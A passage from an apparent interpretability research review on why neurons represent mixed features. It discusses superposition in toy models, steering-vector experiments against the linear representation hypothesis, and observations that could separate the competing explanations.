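Six neurons are enough to represent eight famous people, and 12 are enough for 64. With 64 people, each neuron fires for half of them, and those people may have nothing in common because the codes are arbitrary. Cammarata argues that training doesn't produce this kind of tangled network. The network shows that superposition could save many neurons, but someone chose its weights by hand instead of training it.

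One apparent example of training finding such a solution has become less convincing. In an earlier toy model, 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 separate ReLU functions, with a lower loss than if they had computed only 50. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to a noisy residual stream, which mixed the inputs and so changed the outputs the network had to learn. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did get a network to share computation between neurons, but only with a loss that punishes large errors more heavily. Training can therefore find these solutions under some conditions, but we don't know whether language model training meets those conditions.

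### Directions whose meaning depends on strength

In November, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reported two experiments that contradict the assumption that a direction in a model's activations has one meaning, which becomes stronger as the direction is scaled up. Researchers on both sides often make this assumption. SAEs rely on it, and so do many interpretations of what a neuron adds to the residual stream.

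Both experiments used steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the first, Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four lengths, and not towards the other three. One task was to write a response with negative sentiment. In the second, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model towards its own task. Their sum steered the model towards an unrelated third task instead of a combination of the first two.

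A few ReLU neurons are enough to produce this kind of effect. Let h be the strength of a direction, and suppose that a later layer calculates

ReLU(h) − 2 ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2).

The result is 0 when h = 0, 1 when h = 1, and 0 when h is 2 or more. A network with several such groups of neurons could respond differently to each strength.

Hewitt found these vectors by training them, and a vector with thousands of entries leaves plenty of room for unusual solutions, so they may not resemble anything the model produces on its own. Hewitt expected this objection and saw no reason to consider SAE directions or differences between average activations more natural, especially since trained vectors steer models better. Hewitt argued that anyone who thinks the difference matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes these vectors, but acknowledged that some directions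 might really be linear.

Researchers could test this on neurons by measuring how strongly a neuron activates on ordinary text, then adding its output vector at different strengths within that range. If the vector's effect changed from one concept to another, a single label for the neuron's output would be misleading, even if the same inputs always activated the neuron. If the effect only became stronger, Hewitt's results would matter less for single neurons, though they would still be evidence against assuming that every direction behaves this way.

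### Observations that would separate the accounts

Several of these explanations could produce the same list of a neuron's strongest activations, so the list can't distinguish between them. The explanations differ in how the neuron's meanings developed, how later neurons use them, and what happens when researchers change the network.

| Explanation of mixed neurons | Observation that would favour it |
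|---|---|
| Superposition among neurons | Unrelated features share neurons, and later neurons recover them separately |
| Recursive generalisation | Each new meaning develops from one that the neuron already had, and early meanings predict later ones |
| Coarser concepts in small networks | As networks shrink, neurons combine different kinds of car before they combine cars with dogs |
| Poorly trained deep layers | Better architecture removes the mixtures without adding neurons, even in layers that need more features than they have neurons |
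| Superposition only in the residual stream | In a model at full capacity, features overlap in the stream, but each MLP layer has no more separate functions than neurons |
| Accidental sharing | The random starting weights predict which features will share a neuron, even when other neurons are free |
| Rotated features | One rotation gives every feature its own axis, with no overlap left |

Another test would be to repeat training from different random starts. The combinations of features should vary widely between runs if neurons combine features arbitrarily, but similar combinations should recur more often than chance if neurons spread into related concepts. Researchers would need to compare pairs of features that are equally common and equally likely to appear together, since those properties also affect which features can share a neuron without much interference.
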